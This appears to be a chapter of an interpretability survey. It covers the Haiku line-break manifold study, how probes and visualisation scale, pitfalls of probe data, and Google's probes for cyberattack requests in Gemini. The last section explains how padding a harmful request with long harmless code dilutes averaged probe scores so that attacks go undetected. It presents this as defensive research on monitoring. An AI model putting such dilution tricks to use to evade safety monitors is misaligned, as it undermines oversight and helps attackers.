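The arithmetic study used each method where it worked best, with visualisation on a network of two units and diagnostic classifiers on one of 15. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used both methods, along with interventions, on a single representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers wanted to know how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width.

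### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length, so a model that predicts the next token in such texts has to predict the line breaks too. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only numbers that stand for tokens, which don't show how many characters each token has.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts whose lines have at most 50 characters. One ends in the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the other has 50 in place of 13. Both unfinished lines have 42 characters. Element 50 is tin, which brings the line to 46 characters, including the space. Element 13 is aluminium, which the model would spell the American way, "aluminum", bringing the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a line break.

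The prompt doesn't include the maximum line length, so the model has to infer it. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so this line alone shows only that the maximum is between 49 and 52. Haiku still gave the line break a probability of 0.79 in the aluminium prompt.

For systematic tests, the researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly from the third line onwards. A short program can label each token in such text with its *character count*, the number of characters since the last line break.

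### A number, ten features and a curve

A linear regression predicting the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) accounted for 98.5% of the variation (R² = 0.985). If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, its typical error would be about five characters.

A regression can predict the count accurately even if Haiku doesn't store it as a position along a straight line. On a spiral staircase, for example, a person's height above the floor gives the exact step number, although the steps also go round in a circle. A regression that predicts the step from the height would score perfectly without detecting the circle.

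A dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, gave the first signs of a more complicated shape. Gurnee and colleagues drew an *attribution graph* for the aluminium prompt, a diagram of how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. Two features active on the word "called" seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 and of 45 to 65. The researchers then calculated every feature's average activation at each count, and found ten features whose activation rose and fell smoothly. Each covers a range of counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features are active. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so this division isn't peculiar to one dictionary.

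Since neighbouring features overlap, the researchers suspected that the ten features were approximating a continuous curve. To draw it, they averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each character count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix, and in the other three they form a more complex twist. When the researchers rebuilt the hidden states from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks. The 95% applies only to the averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual tokens, so six dimensions are far from a full description of the hidden state.

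The regression showed that the count is easy to extract, and the picture suggested how the model keeps 150 counts apart. On a straight line with equal steps, the hidden state for 150 would have to be much longer than the one for 1. But a transformer rescales hidden states to similar lengths before using them, which would squeeze the high counts together. On a curve that bends through six dimensions, the states can have similar lengths but point in different directions. Giving each count its own direction would separate them even better, but would use 150 dimensions of the residual stream.

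### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the leading components from the hidden states in one early layer and compared the effect with removing random directions. Removing the components made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They also replaced the count in the aluminium prompt with other counts, by changing the hidden state h to

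h − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average hidden state at a count of 42 and μ_c is the average at the new count c. They did this in three neighbouring layers for the last word, "called", and made a matching change for the word before it. Changing only the part of the hidden state within the six components was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

The substitution is the better evidence because it tests a specific prediction and moves the hidden state to another part of the curve on which hidden states normally lie.

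### What 150 classifiers added

Gurnee and colleagues then trained a diagnostic classifier with 150 labels, one for each count. Its typical error was five characters, so it was hardly more precise than the regression. However, it learned a separate weight vector for each count, and these 150 vectors could be compared with one another and with the model's own weights.

The score for each label was highest at the correct count and fell on either side, as one would expect. Further away it rose again slightly. The researchers call this *ringing* and attribute it to fitting many directions into few dimensions. A circle of points in five dimensions shows the effect. Let the point at angle θ have the coordinates

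v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

The cosine similarity of two points at an angle d from each other is then

(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5.

The similarity is 1 for identical points, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 108°, 0 again at 144°, and 0.2 at 180°. With 150 dimensions, it could fall to zero and stay there.

The rebound in the classifier's scores is therefore not evidence that the model confuses distant counts. The average hidden states and the directions of the ten features have the same pattern of similarities, although neither came from the classifier, so the curve is unlikely to be an artefact of any one method.

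### Comparing the count with the line width

The classifier's weights were most useful for finding out how the model notices that a line is nearly full. This happens in *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token the score

(W_Q h) · (W_K h′),

where h is the hidden state at the current token, h′ is the hidden state at the earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are the head's weights. It copies mainly from the tokens with the highest scores.

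At each line break, the hidden state encodes the length of the line that just ended. The researchers trained another classifier for these line widths, again with 150 labels. They then multiplied the count classifier's weight vectors by W_Q and the width classifier's by W_K, which let them see how a head compares counts with widths without running the model on more text.

Gurnee and colleagues found that before this multiplication, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for the same width, but with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After it, in a head they call a *boundary head*, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

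The circle in five dimensions also shows why a curve is useful. One matrix can rotate each pair of cosine and sine coordinates so that every v(θ) moves to v(θ + s), which shifts all the counts by the same amount. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the score could only depend on their product. For a count of 45, the score would be 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, although only the first line is nearly full.

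One boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. The model therefore combines several heads with different shifts. When the researchers plotted the heads' outputs in two dimensions, each head's output moved along a nearly straight line as the number of remaining characters changed, but the sum of the outputs formed a curve on which these numbers were evenly spaced. As before, removing these two dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks.

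Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from averages and used it to predict line breaks in real data, with an AUC of 0.91.

They also examined how the model computes the count. Five heads in layer 0 each roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct the estimate for unusually long or short tokens. Together these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

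This account led to a test that did not require editing the hidden states. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to the symbols "@@" in a format used to list code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line length, and this disrupted the prediction of the line break. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few with a large effect were mostly symbols from code, and sequences that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to have larger effects. The researchers could therefore use what they had learned about the heads to find inputs that disrupt the model's predictions.

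### Why starting with classifiers failed

Gurnee and colleagues started with diagnostic classifiers and patching, partly to find out whether they needed the dictionary of features at all. They made little progress, although the finished study may make a classifier look like a good place to start. They had trained classifiers for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They didn't know that the count and the width were separate quantities, or that the model represents the width only at line breaks. They had also begun with regressions that look for a single direction.

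Browsing the features didn't solve the problem by itself either. The researchers saw dozens of features related to line breaks, but couldn't tell how they differed by looking at the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they plotted the features' activations on the synthetic text, where they knew every character count. These plots needed the same labels as a classifier, but the researchers had learned from the features which labels would be useful.

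This is one team's recollection rather than a controlled comparison, and the team had an interest in its dictionary succeeding. Ten years earlier, Karpathy and colleagues had found a cell that tracked the position in a line, so someone else might have thought of the character count immediately. The regression would then have produced its R² of 0.985 on the first attempt. It would have been harder to guess that the model stores the line width at the line breaks, or that several heads compare it with the count at different shifts.

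Gurnee and colleagues also warn that studying the curve directly takes researchers a lot of time. It is straightforward for a known quantity that varies continuously, such as a count, because one can average the hidden states at each value and put the averages in order. More complex concepts may have no obvious order. The dictionary of features doesn't require one, but it breaks a single curve into ten pieces and the comparison of count and width into many interactions between pieces. The researchers call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" and hope for methods that find such curves automatically.

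### The curve in training and in open models

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari tracked how such a curve formed in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace for the count had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. This links the curve to learning in a way that a study of one finished model can't, although a model trained on a single task may learn differently from Haiku.

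Outside researchers can't repeat the original study exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights. The closest to a broad reproduction is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used text wrapped at 150 characters. The best R² for each of seven open models ranged from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, and came from a layer between 3 and 18, later than in Haiku. Size alone didn't explain how well models predicted line breaks, since Pythia-410m got 63.8% of them right and the much larger GPT-2 XL got only 19.7%. The report is self-published. It shows that many models represent the count, but it includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that they use it.

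The results from open models also suggest caution about the word "helix". In three models from different developers, T-Tech found that the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150 at which the text was wrapped. Three separate models are unlikely to share a built-in cycle of that length, so the turn probably depends on the range of counts in the data. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, extended the range to 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. The curve made no second turn, and the share of variance explained by an ideal helix fell from 69% to 18%.

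Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked this model for a sentence of a given length, such as ten words, three attention heads responded more strongly as the sentence approached that length. When the model had to infer the length of random strings from earlier examples, the same heads aligned a curve for the current position with a curve for the expected length, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. The researchers also changed the length the model expected by replacing hidden states at the ends of the earlier strings. This evidence is stronger than T-Tech's, but not fully independent of the Haiku study, which two of the three researchers had led.

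Todd and colleagues compared the two methods most directly, in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. They defined one three-dimensional subspace by applying PCA to the average hidden states, and another by training three linear models to predict the character count and its position on a helix. On 150-character lines, removing the PCA subspace raised Llama's average line-break error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing the linear models' subspace had little effect at the line widths used to train those models.

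The linear models had found directions from which the count can be read, but the rest of the model could evidently work without them. The linear models' weights may have pointed away from the differences between the averages, as Mehrafarin and Konstas found for their classifiers. Other directions may also still have encoded the count, since the researchers removed only one set.

The subspace from the linear models was a better guide for training than the PCA subspace. Todd and colleagues trained Llama to move its hidden states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error across all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters when the helix was in the linear models' subspace, but only to 13.2 when it was in the PCA subspace. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so most of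 the improvement depended on changes elsewhere in the hidden state.

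## How each method copes with larger networks and more complex data

Hupkes and colleagues predicted that diagnostic classifiers would scale better than most visualisation, both to larger networks and to more realistic data. Larger networks mean more work because they have more units and layers, while more complex data make it easier to mistake one property for another. The two don't always occur together. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a large network, but the character count is a simple property and easy to label. Researchers may also have a small network whose data nobody knows how to label.

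### The cost of reading every unit

Testing how well people understand every unit is expensive even for a modest image network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused a test from earlier experiments by Borowski and colleagues, in which people must choose between two photographs, and gave it to about 30 online workers per unit. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1) this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, or around $3.60 per unit. At the same rate, testing the 524,000 units of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) would cost about $1.9 million, and testing the 10 million features in the dictionary for Haiku would cost about $36 million.

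Feature visualisation also takes computing time. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL needs two to three minutes for a unit inside a network, so making images for 7,000 units would take one machine about 12 days. Older methods can be faster, but their images become harder to interpret in larger, modern networks. Researchers had also tuned most of the settings to suit GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a procedure to adjust the most important ones for each network. They did not use synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

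Plots of a whole layer avoid this problem. A PCA plot has two axes whether the layer has 70 units or 4,000, although it may leave out more of the important information in the larger layer.

### Labels written by a language model

Researchers now usually have a language model describe what each unit responds to. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a standard procedure that goes back to Bills and colleagues in 2023. Researchers give the model texts that activate a feature most, texts that don't activate it, and examples from each range of activation in between, and the model writes a description. To score the description, they have the model estimate the feature's activations on further texts, then compute the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

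The work still grows with the number of features, but it now takes computing time instead of people's time. Others can also reuse the results, and the website Neuronpedia provides descriptions for some public dictionaries. Including texts from the lower activation ranges improves on lists of the top ten.

Automatic descriptions of features aren't always reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and found a feature that separated Italian examples from others with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

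In another case, the description was correct but left out an important limitation. A feature for "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tested the phrase itself in different languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Scoring the description on English texts alone would not have revealed this.

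Average scores can also mislead, because they count rare and common features equally. Suppose a dictionary has 99,000 clear features that each respond to one pair of words and score 0.9, and 1,000 vague features that score 0.1. The average is 0.89. But if each vague feature is active on 10% of all tokens and each clear one on one token in 100,000, a typical token activates 100 vague features and one clear one. Weighting the scores by how often each feature is active lowers the average to 0.11. Smith and colleagues make this argument with a similar invented dictionary and recommend reporting both averages. Their own dictionaries contained features that were active very often and hard to interpret.

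### Reader accuracy in larger image networks

There was some reason to hope the units of larger networks would be easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to represent several features with the same unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that resemble people's more closely, so they may use features that people recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Most were trained on about a million photographs, but two were trained on 400 million images. They drew 84 units at random from each network so that nobody could pick the clearest ones.

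With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. They did worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them, and tended to help less in networks that classified images more accurately. One network had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Its synthetic images were more useful than those of the same network without this training, but still much less useful than photographs.

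Larger networks and more training data did not make units easier to interpret on average. However, in the two networks trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in earlier layers. This pattern was much weaker in networks of the same designs trained on a million photographs.

The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply between the most extreme photographs and those at the 99th percentile of activation, where accuracy with synthetic images was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They thought it unlikely that units respond to something else at these lower activations, because the distribution of activations has a single peak. This isn't conclusive, since one peak can contain several kinds of image.

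The largest network in this study is small by current standards, and the networks differ in design as well as size. The study also tests only single units, so weighted sums of units, such as those in a sparse autoencoder, may still become easier to interpret as networks grow.

### Where to put the classifier

A wider layer adds little work for a linear classifier. Most of the extra work in a larger network comes from having more places to test. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and 3,072 units in its residual stream. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 29,000 hidden states, including the input vectors, or about 89 million numbers. The researcher has to decide which hidden states to give the classifier.

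One way to probe a large network is to fix the token position and try every layer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for three properties of a user's request on the last token of the prompt, at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. These 96 classifiers are easy to fit, and the best layers for the three properties were 14, 7 and 16. But picking the best of many results favours lucky ones. The best of 32 classifiers that guess at random between two equally likely answers, each tested on 400 examples, would score about 55% on average if their errors were independent. Choo and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the layers on one set of requests and measuring accuracy on another.

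Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, instead gave one classifier the hidden states from all layers and tokens. The classifier condenses each layer's tokens into one vector, then combines these vectors into one. They compared three ways of doing this: a fixed rule such as averaging, a weighted average with learned weights, and a more flexible method based on attention. They tested the classifier on detecting toxic prompts and measured its performance by the *F1 score*, which is high only if it catches most of the toxic prompts and most of the prompts it flags are toxic.

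| Network | Parameters in total | Parameters used per token | Fixed rule | Learned weights | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 3 billion | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

Meyoyan and Del Corro expect classifiers to become more accurate on stronger networks, but the scores don't rise steadily with size. The scores are also a poor test of this expectation, because the two larger networks use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Meyoyan and Del Corro cite another classifier, ShieldHead, which reads only the last layer. It scored 64.3 on a network with 8 billion parameters and 67.7 on one with 27 billion, but these two networks come from different developers, so the difference may not be due to size.

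Using attention instead of a fixed rule raised the score by 9 to 11 points, considerably more than changing the network did. But these attention-based classifiers have 26 to 35 million weights, so while they may be good detectors, their accuracy is weaker evidence about what the network represents.

A diagnostic classifier may need more labelled examples when a layer is wider, as Cover's theorem implies, but researchers can use the same labelled texts for every network, so they rarely have to label new ones.

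### How many units a property takes up

Classifiers can also show whether larger networks give more properties their own unit. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *sparse classifiers*, which have at most k nonzero weights. If a classifier with k = 1 works well, a single unit is enough to detect the property. They used seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Because these models have similar designs and learned from the same text, differences between them are much easier to attribute to size than differences between unrelated networks.

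Finding the best k units is hard because a layer with 16,000 units has about 128 million possible pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They then trained a classifier on these units, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer and fewer units, from 256 down to one.

Across more than 100 properties, the number of units needed fell on average as the models grew, but the trend varied a lot from one property to another. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer units in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" needed about the same number in models of every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest units. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that large models have room for rarer properties but also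 split up common ones. A small model might have one unit for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting.

A property is easier to visualise when it has its own unit, but that unit is harder to find in a larger model. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 units and the largest about 524,000. Single units may also matter less in large models. Removing a unit that responds to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest.

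Many units in early layers respond to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three such units that were all active on "social security". A person looking at any one of them would also see many other phrases, some with higher activations. But those other phrases were different for each unit, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. A sparse classifier can find such a combination directly, but only if someone has thought to look for the property.

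### What the examples have to rule out

A program generated the labels for the arithmetic sums. For ordinary text, the researcher has to define the property and choose "no" examples that separate it from similar properties. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a classifier for politicians, which may detect anything political if all the "no" examples are names of other people, or any person if they are random words.

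Their results include several such near misses. Units that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport also responded to other words about that sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to detect references to Canada. Another unit detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the text they examined. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that random "no" examples rarely include them.

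The "yes" and "no" examples may also differ in irrelevant ways. To detect harmful requests, Smith and colleagues took harmful examples from one existing collection and harmless ones from another. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, where ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often ended in a space.

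In both cases, the researchers discovered the flaw by looking at sparse autoencoder features that distinguished the two groups. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed it from the classifier alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found the full stops without a sparse autoencoder. They applied an ordinary linear classifier to 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks. A person can therefore treat the classifier's weighted sum as a new unit and interpret it from its top examples, like any other unit.

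Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority judgement differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. Language models also make mistakes, and native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels. Even that lower rate makes an accuracy of 85% on CoLA hard to interpret.

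Visualisation doesn't need labels, but it also has trouble with complex data. Gurnee and colleagues showed that one unit in the smallest Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases. But when they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the unit's top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". As in the BERT study, the top examples alone would have suggested a much simpler meaning.

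### When the wording misleads

Choo and colleagues directly tested how much classifiers depend on wording. They labelled requests to an AI assistant with three yes-or-no properties: whether the assistant needs outside information, whether it must process the information, for example by calculating, and whether carrying out the request would change something, as making a booking does. They trained linear classifiers on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others.

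They also tested the classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is already in the request. The table shows how often all three labels were correct.

| What the classifier receives | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
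| Hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Hidden states of Qwen 3 8B | 92.50% | 62.27% |
| Hidden states of Gemma 2 9B | 94.78% | 60.91% |
| Hidden states of Mistral 7B | 92.50% | 58.18% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Sentence vectors from a separate model, E5 | 84.13% | 37.27% |

Guessing would get all three labels right for 12.5% of the ordinary requests. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reaches 83%, compared with 94% for Llama's hidden states, so most of that 94% is possible without understanding the request. On the misleading requests, the hidden states' advantage over word counts grows from about 11 points to 22. The hidden states evidently contain something beyond the wording, but the classifiers also relied considerably on the wording.

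When a request's wording was misleading, the accuracy of the classifier for Llama varied greatly by property. It was 97% for whether the request would change something, 73% for whether it needed outside information, and 67% for whether it needed processing. One likely reason is that Choo and colleagues defined the first property by the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user intends to book one. A property defined by particular words is easier to detect than one that depends on the meaning of the whole request.

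It's hard to tell how much of the drop comes from errors by the classifiers. The misleading title may have led Llama itself to the wrong label, in which case its hidden state would contain that label and the classifier would have read it correctly. The same problem arose with the GRU on right-branching sums. Choo and colleagues asked the models to label the ordinary requests, but not the misleading ones. Llama got all three labels right for 68% of the ordinary requests. Language models also wrote and checked the misleading requests, so they may differ from real users' requests.

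### Sparse features or raw hidden states?

If wording misleads classifiers, it might help to train them on features from a sparse autoencoder. People can often interpret these features, and a classifier limited to a few of them should have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant details. The benefit should be greatest when labels are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average value differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared this classifier with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw hidden states.

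To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, because choosing by test results could favour a method that did well by chance. They then asked whether adding sparse features to the options improves this researcher's test results.

With plenty of reliable data, the researcher would have chosen sparse features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse. Sparse features also did not improve the average result with as few as two training examples, or when the share of "yes" examples ranged from 5% to 95%. When up to half the training labels were wrong, the validation labels were unreliable as well, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one classifier of each type directly and again found no advantage for sparse features. They then changed the kind of text between training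 and testing in eight datasets, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers on sparse features often generalised less well to the changed text than those on raw hidden states.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for sparse features, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse features won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the raw hidden states they were compared with still came from the last token. When the classifier for the hidden states could learn which tokens to use, sparse features won on only 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a shorter account of the project, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative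 to compare them with.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result on harmful requests. They trained their classifiers on 4,046 requests to Gemma-2-9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources that included new ways of disguising harmful requests. A linear classifier on the raw hidden states had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. About 20 sparse features were enough to fit the training data, but classifiers using them did noticeably worse on the new sources. The researchers had expected the opposite.

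This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reconstructed hidden states instead of the originals, its AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.048 on the new ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so that the correct answers were known, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features.

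The comparison by Smith and colleagues slightly favours raw hidden states, because the researchers had used sparse features to find and remove flaws such as the question marks. Otherwise, the linear classifier would probably have learned these flaws. These tests also cover only what Peng and colleagues call known concepts.

The AUC of 0.999 on new kinds of request is not directly comparable with the 60% that Choo and colleagues found, because an AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples on one property, while the 60% requires three correct labels at once. But the training data probably also explain some of the gap. Smith and colleagues included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. A classifier that relied only on dangerous words would have got these wrong during training. The classifiers of Choo and colleagues had no misleading examples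 to learn from. If this explanation is right, classifiers can cope with misleading wording, but only if someone anticipates how it might mislead and includes examples in the training data.

### The scaling claim, part by part

Hupkes and colleagues claimed that diagnostic classifiers would scale to larger recurrent networks, deeper ones and real data. They were right about larger networks. The type of linear model they fitted to 15 units also works on language models with billions of parameters, where it often does better than newer methods. There is little evidence that its accuracy improves with network size, but the claim doesn't require that.

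Classifiers also work in deeper networks, where researchers can try every layer automatically, but they need separate data for choosing the layer. A classifier that combines many layers and tokens also reveals less about any one hidden state. For recurrent networks, the best evidence comes from LSTMs with hundreds or thousands of units, such as the one in which Giulianelli and colleagues tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. Most of the later evidence comes from transformers, so classifiers scale to more kinds of network than Hupkes and colleagues claimed.

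The claim about real data holds only under certain conditions. Classifiers often reach high accuracy on real text, but a high score is weaker evidence that the network represents the property than it was for the sums. The wording alone may reveal the property, the labels may be wrong, or the "no" examples may not rule out a similar property. Using a classifier that takes little compute to train doesn't make these problems easier to solve.

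The claim was fair for the visualisation methods that Hupkes and colleagues tried. A person can't inspect half a million units one at a time, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that single units become clearer in larger networks. The claim was less fair to plots of whole layers, which had worked for Elman's 70 units and later revealed the curve in Haiku. Automated descriptions can now cover millions of features, although some descriptions are wrong. Researchers can also produce plots and feature dictionaries for tasks such as translation, where they lack the labels to train a classifier.

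## What use in deployed models has shown

A diagnostic classifier that works out a property by itself can mislead researchers who want to know what a network represents. This doesn't matter to a company that wants to catch dangerous requests to its language model, because it only needs accurate predictions. Diagnostic classifiers also need little extra computation, because they use hidden states that the language model computes anyway. Having a second model of similar ability check every request could double the computation.

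### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifiers use hidden states from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. This work informed the classifiers that Google has added to the public version of Gemini.

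A prompt produces one hidden state per token, but the monitor needs a single decision. The simplest solution is to compute a weighted sum for each of the n tokens and average the results:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ.

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails when a harmful request comes with a lot of harmless text. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. If someone adds 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to almost exactly −1.

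A classifier with *attention* learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the hidden state after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are learned vectors. The problem remains in longer prompts. If each of the 50 harmful tokens has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they have 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 5% in a prompt of 900,000.

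A classifier could use the highest token score in a prompt instead of the average, since extra text can't lower the highest score. But a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a classifier that computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Text outside the highest-scoring stretch then has no influence on the result, and a single stray token usually has less influence than it would if the classifier took the highest single-token score.

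The researchers trained most of the classifiers only on short prompts. For the test with long prompts, they combined ordinary coding requests with public code into prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and hid harmful requests in similar material. They also asked three Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary requests: short / long | Missed attacks: short / long | Weighted error |
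| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of linear scores | 1.05% / 0.5% | 13.69% / 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% / 0.0% | 9.98% / 87.88% | 3.53% |
| The same, but taking the highest scores | 1.88% / 43.97% | 8.35% / 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention within ten tokens | 0.7% / 1.23% | 8.58% / 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, with long prompts in training | 0.6% / 1.17% | 9.40% / 1.34% | 2.38% |
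| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% / 0.2% | 11.37% / 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% / 0.7% | 8.58% / 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% / 0.2% | 16.01% / 13.42% | 2.21% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The weighted error in the last column also covers other tests, such as harmless questions about security. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a classifier that catches 91% of attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary requests would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught. But this weighting can hide serious failures. Attention over the whole prompt missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, yet its weighted error is lower than that of Flash Lite.

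The ten-token classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Kramár and colleagues call its performance "comparable" to that of language models, which is more accurate than their statement elsewhere that it performs better. In the table, it outperforms only Flash Lite.

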